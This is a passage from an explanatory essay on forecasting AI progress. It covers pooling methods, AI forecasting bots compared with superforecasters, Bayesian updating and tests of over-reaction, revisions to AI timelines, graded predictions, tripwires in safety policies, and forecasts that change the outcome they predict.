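Satopää and colleagues got their best results by also pushing the pooled forecast further from 50%, a step called extremizing. The reasoning is that if each person has different evidence, the group should be more confident than its members. On the Metaculus questions, strong extremizing made the log score worse. Extremizing is risky for AI forecasts because forecasters tend to read the same reports and look at the same charts.

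Neither test settles which method is best for AI. Confident low forecasts have done badly on several AI questions, and the geometric mean gives them a lot of influence. If the event happens, a pooled forecast of 12.5% gets a log score of 2.08, compared with 1.35 for a forecast of 26% (lower is better).

The mean is also the right way to combine the three models above, because their weights are the chances that each model is correct. The geometric mean of odds would give 31% instead of 37%, because it would give the sceptical base rate more influence than its 20% weight justifies. When combining people's forecasts, the choice depends on why they disagree. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if Ana and Ben have different evidence, and the mean makes more sense if one of them has misunderstood the situation and nobody can tell which.

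### Forecasts from AI systems

AI systems can now supply forecasts cheaply, and on short-range questions they are about as accurate as the best people. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. On yes-or-no questions, its score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots trailed by 20 points, roughly what they would lose by giving each actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance.

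Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Using more bots didn't help either, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. But AI systems took the top two places in September in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) gives up an earlier view that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but the contest results support this change of view.

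ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows a similar result. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that the best AI systems score 68.8, superforecasters 68.9 and ordinary people 62.8. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. The institute's article *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* notes that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024. The comparison therefore relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty.

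Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that this is unfair to the superforecasters, who mostly worked alone and rarely updated their answers, although teamwork and updating are a large part of their method. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. *Not So Fast* also points out that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, and a system that copies the market can be accurate without adding any information.

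Superforecasters expected this result to take longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a LEAP survey published in February 2026, their median date for AI to beat them on ForecastBench was 2028. AI had roughly matched them by July. Many had also said that an AI win would mean little, because the test favours questions with plenty of data.

Success on such questions may not carry over to the conditional and causal questions that matter most for AI policy. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute think AI has improved since then but is still behind the best superforecasters. Causal questions are harder still. For example, if a party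 tends to win elections when the economy is already weak, a forecast of the economy "if that party wins" will be pessimistic even if the party does no harm.

AI progress is hard for both human and AI forecasters to predict. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

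More capable language models can make worse long-range forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 30 models give ranges instead of single probabilities. In a computer strategy game, the correlation between a model's general ability and its accuracy fell from +0.67 at the shortest forecast horizon to −0.42 at the longest. The same thing happened with simulated epidemics, which grow exponentially and then decline. But the more capable models did better when growth was linear before a similar drop.

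The more capable models raised their 90th percentiles to follow the exponential growth, so when growth stopped, their forecasts were much further off than those of less capable models. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of the 1980s, wrote that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. Brier scores on yes-or-no questions didn't reveal the error, because they don't depend on how far above the threshold a forecast goes.

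Time horizons and AI revenue also grow exponentially and could slow abruptly, so an AI system should carefully check its upper estimates for them. But these trends have mostly continued so far, so the possibility of a slowdown isn't a reason to lower every such forecast.

A forecaster can also check whether an AI system's probabilities are consistent with each other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured how much someone could be sure of winning by betting against a model's probabilities. If a model gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite, a bettor who sells a $1 bet on each at those prices collects $1.10 and pays out exactly $1. The inconsistency was substantial, especially among events with complicated logical links, and irrelevant details could make it ten times worse.

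*Latent Coherence* (2026) found that newer models pass the simplest checks, such as giving probabilities for a set of alternatives that add up to almost exactly 100%. But splitting a question into conditional parts rarely made their forecasts more accurate. The estimate for each part can be wrong, which is also a risk for human forecasters who split questions this way.

### Is any single number justified?

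Some critics think nobody can justify a precise probability for something like AGI. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for doing so. AGI looks much more like uncertainty, since it has no close precedents and the choice of reference class can change the estimate by a large factor. Supporters of imprecise probabilities would report a range, such as Davidson's 1% to 18% for AGI by 2036, without choosing a number inside it.

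The usual reply is that making a decision means taking a position on the probability, at least implicitly. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would save $20 billion if AGI arrives by 2036 and nothing otherwise. If it wants only to minimize expected cost, it should spend the money when the chance of AGI by 2036 is above 5%. Whether or not it spends the money, it will act as if the chance were on one side of 5% or the other.

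That reply is right that the government has to choose, but a single choice shows only whether the government's probability is above or below the threshold. A range is often enough to make that choice. If the preparations cost $100 million, the threshold is 0.5%, and spending is worthwhile at every probability in the range. If they cost $5 billion, the threshold is 25%, and spending isn't worthwhile at any of them. A more exact number matters only when the threshold falls inside the range.

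The philosopher Adam Elga gave a stronger argument for single numbers in 2010. Adapted to this range, it involves two bets. The first wins $90 if AGI arrives by 2036 and loses $10 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking at any probability above 10%. The second loses $85 if AGI arrives by then and wins $15 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking at any probability below 15%. Together they pay $5 whatever happens. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one of them. Someone with a range of 1% to 18% could justify refusing each bet in turn, and so miss the certain $5. Defenders of ranges reply that a person who knows both bets are coming can plan to accept both.

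In practice, a forecaster can use a single best estimate when a decision or a score requires one, and keep the range as a record of how firmly they hold it. An 8% chance of AGI by 2036 justifies the same bet today as the roughly 8% chance of drawing an ace from a shuffled pack. But one good study of AI research could double or halve the AGI estimate, whereas no study of past card games should change the odds of drawing an ace.

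## How far new evidence should move a forecast

How far a study should change an estimate depends on how much more likely its findings are if the event is coming than if it isn't. Bayes' rule uses this likelihood ratio to update a forecast. In its odds form, the rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Ana gives fast takeoff a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. A study then finds that AI research has sped up sharply. Ana thinks this finding had a 60% chance of appearing if fast takeoff is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying her odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

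The same evidence would raise a 1% forecast to only 3%, and a 90% forecast to 96%. Two people can therefore agree about how strong a study is and still disagree about takeoff after reading it.

### Hidden, selected and expected evidence

Ana's ratio of 3 assumes she can take the finding at face value. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic can't easily do that, because they can't see most of the evidence. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the redactions include the evidence that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

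Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that the hidden evidence is worthless. If it is, the report had a 40% chance of reaching its conclusion whether or not fast takeoff is coming. The overall chance of that conclusion is then 50% if fast takeoff is coming (halfway between 60% and 40%) and 30% if it isn't (halfway between 20% and 40%). The ratio is 1.67, so Ana's forecast rises to 29% instead of 43%.

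Selective reporting weakens evidence in a similar way. Suppose a company tracks five independent indicators and publishes only the most striking one. Each has the original 60% chance of showing a sharp speed-up if fast takeoff is coming and 20% chance if it isn't. The chance that at least one shows a speed-up is then 99% if fast takeoff is coming and 67% if it isn't. The ratio is about 1.5, so the forecast rises to only 27%.

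Readers can also be selective about which evidence they use. METR's report came out on 5 November, and Naam's argument that AI does far worse on real research work than on benchmarks followed on 21 November. Anyone who raised a forecast because of the first should consider lowering it because of the second. If Naam's figures are 1.5 times as likely without a fast takeoff as with one, Ana's forecast should fall from 43% back to 33%.

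Evidence that a forecaster already expected should have little effect. Mowshowitz complains that many people who changed their timelines in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said how fast they were moving. He asks what they had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find. If Ana had been 90% sure of the finding, it could raise her forecast from 20% to at most 22% (20% ÷ 90%). By the same arithmetic, anyone whose forecast went from 20% to 43% can't have thought the finding more than 47% likely.

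In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people tend to react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will revise their forecasts too much in response to one model's score and too little in response to a trend that has lasted for years.

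### Why the next revision should be unpredictable

Before the study comes out, Ana can work out where each result would leave her. The speed-up has a 28% chance of appearing, because 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%. If it appears, her forecast will be 43%, and if it doesn't, 11%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11% = 20%

The average of the forecasts Ana might hold after reading the study, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, should equal the forecast she started with. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives this rule its name. If the average came to 30% instead, Ana would already have reason to believe 30% and shouldn't wait for the study to change her forecast.

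The rule also means that if one result would count against a forecast, the opposite result must count in favour. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues applied this rule to AI company researchers who expect an Automated Coder soon. If no one at the companies thought it possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do is at least weak evidence for it.

Ana can still say which direction is more likely. Her forecast has a 72% chance of falling, but the fall would be small and the less likely rise would be large. Kokotajlo made a similar prediction in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). He had private information, planned to review his dates within about three months, and expected the review to make them somewhat earlier. His prediction is consistent if he also saw a small chance of a much later date. If he expected earlier dates on average, he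 should have changed them immediately.

Median dates don't follow the rule as neatly as probabilities do. In the earlier example, a milestone has a 15% chance of arriving each year, and its median date is five years away. If a year passes without it, the median is five years away again. The forecaster knows in advance that the date has an 85% chance of moving a year later. This isn't a mistake, because the 15% chance of arrival balances the likely delay. A median date that slips by up to a year in each uneventful year is therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting, but one that slips faster needs another explanation.

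### A test for moving too much or too little

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turn the rule into a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence a forecaster saw. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecaster's probability, p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, average movement over many cases should equal the average fall in uncertainty.

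The equality holds only on average, as a forecast of two heads in two coin tosses shows. The chance starts at 25%, so initial uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero and movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or zero, so total movement is 0.3125 either way. Heads and tails are equally likely on the first toss, so average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

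Now suppose a forecast goes from 50% to 20%, then 60%, then 80%:

movement = 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.29

fall in uncertainty = 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09

A perfectly rational forecaster could move from 50% to 20%, then to 60%, then to 80% one time in eight, even though the movement is more than three times the fall in uncertainty and so looks like overreaction. Suppose the first news is equally likely to move the forecast to 20% or 80%. From 20%, the next news has a one-in-three chance of raising it to 60%, and otherwise rules the event out. From 60%, the last news has a three-in-four chance of raising it to 80%, and otherwise rules the event out.

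A single series of forecasts must be very erratic to be strong evidence that the forecaster is irrational. For forecasts that start at 50% and continue until the answer is known, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster's total movement has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07, and they think the true threshold is closer to 1.31. Low movement in a single series never shows that the forecaster updated too little, because evidence sometimes arrives in many tiny pieces.

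With enough paths, the test works well. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% too much. Among people who updated often, those who moved too much in the first half of a year usually did so again in the second half. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much.

A forecaster can pass the test and still be badly informed, because someone who misses an important study but reacts properly to all the other evidence will move their forecast by the right amount.

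### The AI Futures Project's dates

The table gives median dates for AGI from the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts. Some earlier forecasts used looser definitions of AGI than the group uses now. The April 2026 dates are approximate because they come from subtracting the year-and-a-half shift that the group reported in its medians.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
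| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around New Year 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The table stops before November 2026, when the group put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

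The group has also revised its forecasts for other milestones. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, and to November 2027 in August. His median for a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, was 2031 in December 2025 and the end of 2028 in August. In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027. The date for the researcher had therefore moved at least a year earlier since August, but someone who compared November's date for the researcher with August's for the Automated Coder would see almost no change.

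The revisions also had different causes. With Lifland's inputs set to their medians, the *AI 2027* model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the model that replaced it in December 2025 predicted December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the delay of about five years:

| Change | Delay | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons grew more slowly than predicted | 0.6 years | New data |
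| Other changes to estimates, mostly about time horizons | 0.4 years | New estimate |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year | New estimate |
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years | Repaired model |
| Experiments need computing power | 1 year | Repaired model |

About three of the five years of delay came from correcting the old model rather than from events in 2025. The model contained an unnoticed assumption that software improvements don't get harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way.

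The revision in April 2026 was mostly a response to new data. The group added results for three new AI models and switched to METR's revised measurements. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, based on his judgement of one impressive model. In August the group adopted new methods, but its forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

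New data also caused the November revision, but under the model, such a large acceleration had been very unlikely. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but couldn't reach strong conclusions. Until they find it, another correction to the model could move the dates again, either earlier or later.

Kokotajlo may have changed his forecast too much. He put the chance of AGI before 2028 at about 50% in January 2025. His published curve suggests roughly 20% in early 2026, and the group's range in November was 35–65%. That is movement of 0.11 to 0.29, with a fall in uncertainty of no more than 0.02. The pattern resembles the worked path above, and both are too short to prove overreaction.

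The median dates alone can't settle the question. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster could produce any sequence of expected dates, however erratic, so a test also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was. Kokotajlo's median moved later by about 1, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 years during 2025, then earlier by 1.5 years. If it is now around the start of 2028, it has moved another 1.5 years, and the squares of all these moves add up to about 8. For someone whose uncertainty has a standard deviation of ten years, a fall to 9.6 years would be enough to justify that much movement. (Strictly, this applies to average dates and not to medians.)

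Lifland's record is better evidence of a forecaster moving too little, at least until 2025. His median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to be earlier or later, the chance of that would be 1 in 32, and uneventful years should have pushed the date later. In 2021 he had assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards short timelines, which was reasonable, but he seems to have given this too much weight.

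### The LEAP panel's second answers

In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP study, 264 experts and superforecasters forecast AI's impact by 2040 twice, in mid-2025 and nine months later. On the Technological Richter Scale, the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The public's average rose by only 0.07. Of the 264, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

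The averages hide a lot of individual movement. If 26% of people moved by more than one level, the average squared movement was at least 0.26. The experts' probabilities in the second survey imply a variance of about 1, so for that movement to be rational, their initial variance would have had to fall by roughly a fifth or more in nine months. That seems like too much to learn about 2040 in so short a time. People also moved in opposite directions after seeing much the same public news. Many of them probably forgot their first answer and gave a somewhat different one.

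This noise mostly cancels out in the group averages, which are a better guide to how people reacted to the news. The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. According to Todd, superforecasters had been among those who most underestimated AI progress, so anyone who knew their record could have guessed which way they would move. That suggests they had reacted too little before 2025.

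The experts' small rise is harder to judge. METR's results almost reached the experts' year-end forecast for time horizons while the survey was still open, so the experts were probably too slow to revise their expectations of technical progress. But AI's impact on society also depends on how quickly people adopt it, and the national figures on growth and employment had given the experts little reason to change their minds about that.

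### Changing dates and unchanged ones

A forecast can be useful even if its date for AGI moves from 2027 to 2030 and back. A forecaster who starts at 50% has to move to reach the right answer, and total movement, measured as the sum of the squared changes, should average 0.25. A forecast for Saturday's weather also changes during the week, and Friday's version is usually better than Monday's. On the Metaculus questions in the previous section, giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the Brier score, so people's revisions contained useful information. Nobody can run that comparison for AGI dates until AGI arrives.

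The critics are right about revisions that come from repairs to a model. Someone who planned around the old model's date of January 2027 was relying partly on a programming error and an assumption that nobody had noticed. Several large repairs in a row are a good reason to trust a model's next date less and give it a wider range.

Some people who don't change their forecasts are dogmatic, but others expected the evidence or have good reasons to think it weak. Someone who had followed Mowshowitz's advice and shortened their timelines in the summer would have had little reason to change them again in November, and might have looked stubborn next to people who were only then shortening theirs.

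Readers can more easily judge whether a change in a forecast is justified if the forecaster said in advance what would prompt one. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that AI revenue at least quadrupling in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and that revenue only doubling or growing less would be evidence for longer ones. He also thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow down within a year or two. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning revenue at more than three times the rate that they and xAI together had reached at the end of 2025, and by November METR had found no slowdown in time horizons. Kokotajlo moved his dates earlier, as he had said he should.

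Sceptics can do the same by naming a result they would expect in 2027 only if fast takeoff were coming. If they would dismiss even the highest benchmark score because benchmarks aren't real work, they can't treat a disappointing score as evidence for their own view.

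## Stating a forecast and acting on it

The statement "AGI by 2028 will transform the economy" contains at least two forecasts and gives no probability for either. It is unclear whether "by 2028" includes 2028. "Transform" is vaguer still, because a forecaster could claim to have been right under very different outcomes. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes a "substantial" scenario, in which the economy grows at twice its normal rate, and an "extreme" one, in which AI outperforms people at most knowledge work. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), GDP in the extreme scenario is 32% larger by 2030 and unemployment is nearly 12%.

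### The claim in separate parts

Ana might rewrite the claim as three forecasts. All the numbers are invented.

| | AGI | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Most of the LEAP panel agrees by the end of 2028 that AGI, as LEAP defines it, exists | US GDP after inflation grows by at least 5% a year on average from 2029 to 2031 | US unemployment averages at least 10% in some year from 2029 to 2031 |
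| Condition | None | AGI arrives by the end of 2028 | AGI arrives by the end of 2028 |
| Probability | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% range | End of 2027 to 2055 | 1% to 7% a year | Highest yearly rate of 4% to 12% |
| Main reason for doubt | AI is weaker at open-ended work than at tasks with checkable answers | Firms adopt AI slowly | People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed |
| What would change Ana's mind | Whether researchers accept most of AI's answers in a large open-ended study in 2027 | Productivity growth above 4% in both 2027 and 2028 | Heavy users of AI cutting jobs faster than similar firms |

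The growth forecast uses a three-year average because a single year can be a rebound from a recession, as 2021 was.

Ana gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and, if it does, a 20% chance that growth then reaches 5%. The chance of both is therefore 5%. Although she takes early AGI seriously, she thinks the original claim is very probably false if it means that both will happen. If it means only that AGI would transform the economy if it came that soon, she gives it 20%. Counting mass unemployment as a transformation too could at most double either probability.

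The 25% chance of AGI is a weighted average of a 30% chance without a deliberate slowdown and a 5% chance with one, assuming a 20% chance that a slowdown happens.

She can also say in advance how much she would change her forecast. She thinks there is a 40% chance that researchers will accept most of AI's answers in the 2027 study. If they do, she will raise her forecast to 40%; otherwise she will lower it to 15%.

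### What readers understand by "likely"

Ana could have written that AGI by 2028 is "a realistic possibility", but her readers would have understood very different things. In *CAPphrase* (2026), the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski published the results of an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated how widely the answers varied:

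| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |

Participants' interpretations of "realistic possibility" varied the most, although British intelligence officials use it to mean 40–50%. Most participants were native English speakers from Britain or the United States, and many were highly educated, so the general public may disagree even more.

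Publishing a list of definitions for probability words doesn't help much. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. With words alone, people's ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. A link to the official definitions raised the overlap to only 39%, and fewer than half of the people who were offered the link clicked on it. Putting the numbers in brackets after the words raised the overlap to 66%.

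### Ten predictions and their grades

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a good published example of a format that others can check. In January, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra named two tasks in each of five areas. The easier one had about an 80% chance of being within AI's abilities by the end of the year, and the harder one about 20%. Cotra therefore expected AI to manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. In August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra graded all ten with help from two AI models:

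| Area | Easier task (80%) | August grade | Harder task (20%) | August grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
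| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Cotra was most clearly wrong about mathematics, where AI progressed much faster than the forecasts implied. Progress in logistics and video roughly matched the forecasts. Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than predicted.

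If the visual novel and the paper count as done, AI has completed three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, for a provisional Brier score of 0.22. If it completes one more easier task by the end of December and no more of the harder ones, the score will be 0.16, which is what a calibrated forecaster should expect from these probabilities. Ten predictions are too few to tell us much about Cotra's calibration, but separate forecasts for tasks such as mathematics and wedding planning show where the errors were, which a single forecast of "fast progress" would not.

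Using two levels of difficulty also exposed a fault in the video predictions. Cotra decided that the thresholds were too close together, because making four coherent minutes may be most of the difficulty of making a ten-minute film. The prediction about a mathematics paper combined two abilities, proving a result and explaining it. By August AI had proved more than a dozen open results, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't explain its research well enough to write the paper. AI has since solved much more famous problems, but that doesn't show whether it can write the paper. Separate predictions for proving and writing would have avoided the ambiguity.

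The wording of the *Slay the Spire 2* prediction also differs slightly between the two posts. The January version requires a win rate comparable to a top player's, while the August version specifies a top player with 50 hours of practice. AI had met neither standard, so the change didn't affect the grade, but it could have in a closer case.

Cotra also gave small probabilities to extreme outcomes, including 10% for near-full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 and 0.5% for a permanent loss of control over AI. Without those figures, a reader could easily have mistaken Cotra's warning that "truly insane outcomes" were possible for a prediction that they would happen.

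### When a more exact number matters

A decision often depends only on whether a probability is above or below some threshold. If preparing for an event costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, the threshold is 10%. Someone who gives the event a 15% chance and someone who gives it 60% should both prepare, and they don't need to settle their disagreement first.

They do need to settle their disagreement if preparing costs 40, because the threshold rises to 40%. The first person, at 15%, should then save the money, and the second, at 60%, should spend it. Preparing wastes 25 on average if 15% is right, and failing to prepare costs an extra 20 on average if 60% is right.

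The threshold is also higher when preparation is less effective. If preparing costs 10 but prevents only half the damage, or 50, the threshold is 20% and the two people disagree again. In general, the threshold is the cost of preparing divided by the damage it would prevent. Arguments about whether a plan would work can therefore matter as much as those about AGI dates.

Vague words are sometimes precise enough to act on. Most readers take "realistic possibility" to mean a chance of 25% or more, so the phrase justifies preparing if the threshold for doing so is 10%. If the threshold were 40%, readers would disagree about whether to prepare.

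### Plans that work tolerably in many futures

When people can't agree on probabilities, they can still compare how badly each plan might turn out. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes robust decision making. Analysts simulate each plan in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures and look for the conditions in which it does badly. Decision-makers can then change the plan to do better in those conditions. RAND has used this method to help a water agency plan for climate change.

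A small example with invented costs shows the idea:

| Plan | AI changes little | Gradual job losses | Sudden mass job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Modernise unemployment benefits | 10 | 14 | 40 |
| Start a full income scheme now | 45 | 40 | 30 |

Modernising benefits is never the cheapest plan, but it costs at most 10 more than the cheapest. Doing nothing can cost 70 more than the cheapest, and the full scheme can cost 45 more.

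Anthropic (2026) takes this approach in its *Economic Policy Framework*, which separates steps that make sense in almost any scenario from responses to keep ready in case jobs disappear. The first group includes modernising the systems that pay unemployment benefits, because many American states still use old ones that were overwhelmed during the pandemic. Anthropic compared three broad scenarios instead of running thousands of simulations, so the framework is an example of robust planning but not of RAND's full method.

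Planners using the method still have to judge what is likely. A planner who leaves out sudden mass job losses will conclude that doing nothing is the most robust plan, but including them may lead the planner to pay too much for protection against something very improbable. For example, if mass job losses have a 1% chance and AI otherwise changes little, doing nothing costs 1 on average and modernising costs 10.3.

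### Tripwires and the danger of acting too late

Another way to act under uncertainty is to agree in advance on a tripwire, an observation that will trigger a particular response. Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses the term for AI capabilities that could pose catastrophic risks and would therefore call for strong, possibly costly safeguards.

Anthropic, for example, promised in the original 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

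A tripwire is little use if nobody can tell whether AI has crossed it. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. Exceptions can also weaken a tripwire. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that Anthropic allows itself to weaken its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and government agencies would file their responses in advance, and could forfeit money if they failed to act.

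The most serious objection to waiting for a tripwire is that the evidence may come too late. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that companies should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, not only once it is definitely dangerous. A broad forecast can lengthen the delay if a government treats "somewhere between 2027 and 2055" as permission to wait.

The reply is that a tripwire should allow for the time a response takes. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when its 50% time horizon reaches a work-year, or 2,000 hours, and safeguards take 18 months to build. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles five times in those 18 months, so the tripwire should be at

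2,000 ÷ 2⁵ = 62.5 hours

AI would reach that level a little over four months after METR's November estimate of 27 hours. If the doubling time is 7 months, the tripwire can be set at about 340 hours. Someone who isn't sure which rate will hold should use the lower figure if acting too late would be much worse than acting too early.

A tripwire set to trigger early will cause more false alarms, and Mengesha warns that these can damage its credibility and create pressure to relax it. One remedy is to start with a limited response, such as more testing, and keep more disruptive ones for stronger evidence.

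Some measures have to start before any tripwire is reached. Anthropic recommends that the government open investment accounts for workers before job losses are visible, because the money needs years to grow. It also notes that the existing trigger for extended unemployment benefits can take effect late, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. When the only useful response is slow and expensive, a government has to decide before the evidence is clear and accept that it may waste the money.

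### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast of dangerous AI by 2028 could persuade governments to slow development, and so turn out wrong. It could also lead them to speed development up. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that warnings about powerful AI made US officials such as Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, want it more. That is plausible but hard to test, because officials had other military reasons to want powerful AI.

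When a forecast affects the outcome, sometimes no probability can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections exceeds 50%, and distancing always keeps infections low. Any forecast above 50% then leads to few infections, and any other forecast leads to many.

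A forecast that changes how people act can still be correct if they react gradually. Suppose warnings cause a slowdown, so that the chance of dangerous AI is 60% minus half the probability a prominent forecaster announces. Announcing 60% lowers the chance to 30%, and announcing 20% leaves it at 50%. Only an announcement of 40% is accurate. If warnings cause a race instead, and the chance is 20% plus half the announced figure, the accurate announcement is again 40%.

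In the race example, the Brier score no longer rewards honesty. Announcing 40% gives an expected score of 0.24. Announcing 0% makes the true chance 20%, so the forecast is wrong but its expected score is 0.20, which is better because lower scores are better. The forecaster gains by making the outcome easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations of a simple setting in which this kind of incentive often produced errors of more than 5–10%. Few AI forecasters have enough influence for this to matter much, but a government's official forecast might have enough.

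The best remedy is usually to give a separate forecast for each response, as Ana did when she gave AGI a 30% chance without a slowdown and a 5% chance with one. In the Covid example, the forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever policymakers do. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can still reward dishonesty in such forecasts, because a forecaster may be able to influence which response occurs.

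To grade such forecasts, someone has to establish which response happened, using a definition fixed in advance. Ana could define a slowdown as a law or agreement that makes a leading company postpone a training run by at least six months. If that happens in 2027 and AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, her 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0025. Her 30% forecast, the warning that may have helped to cause the slowdown, gets no score because its condition wasn't met. Her 20% forecast of a slowdown is scored separately and gets 0.64, a much worse score, because she thought a slowdown was unlikely.
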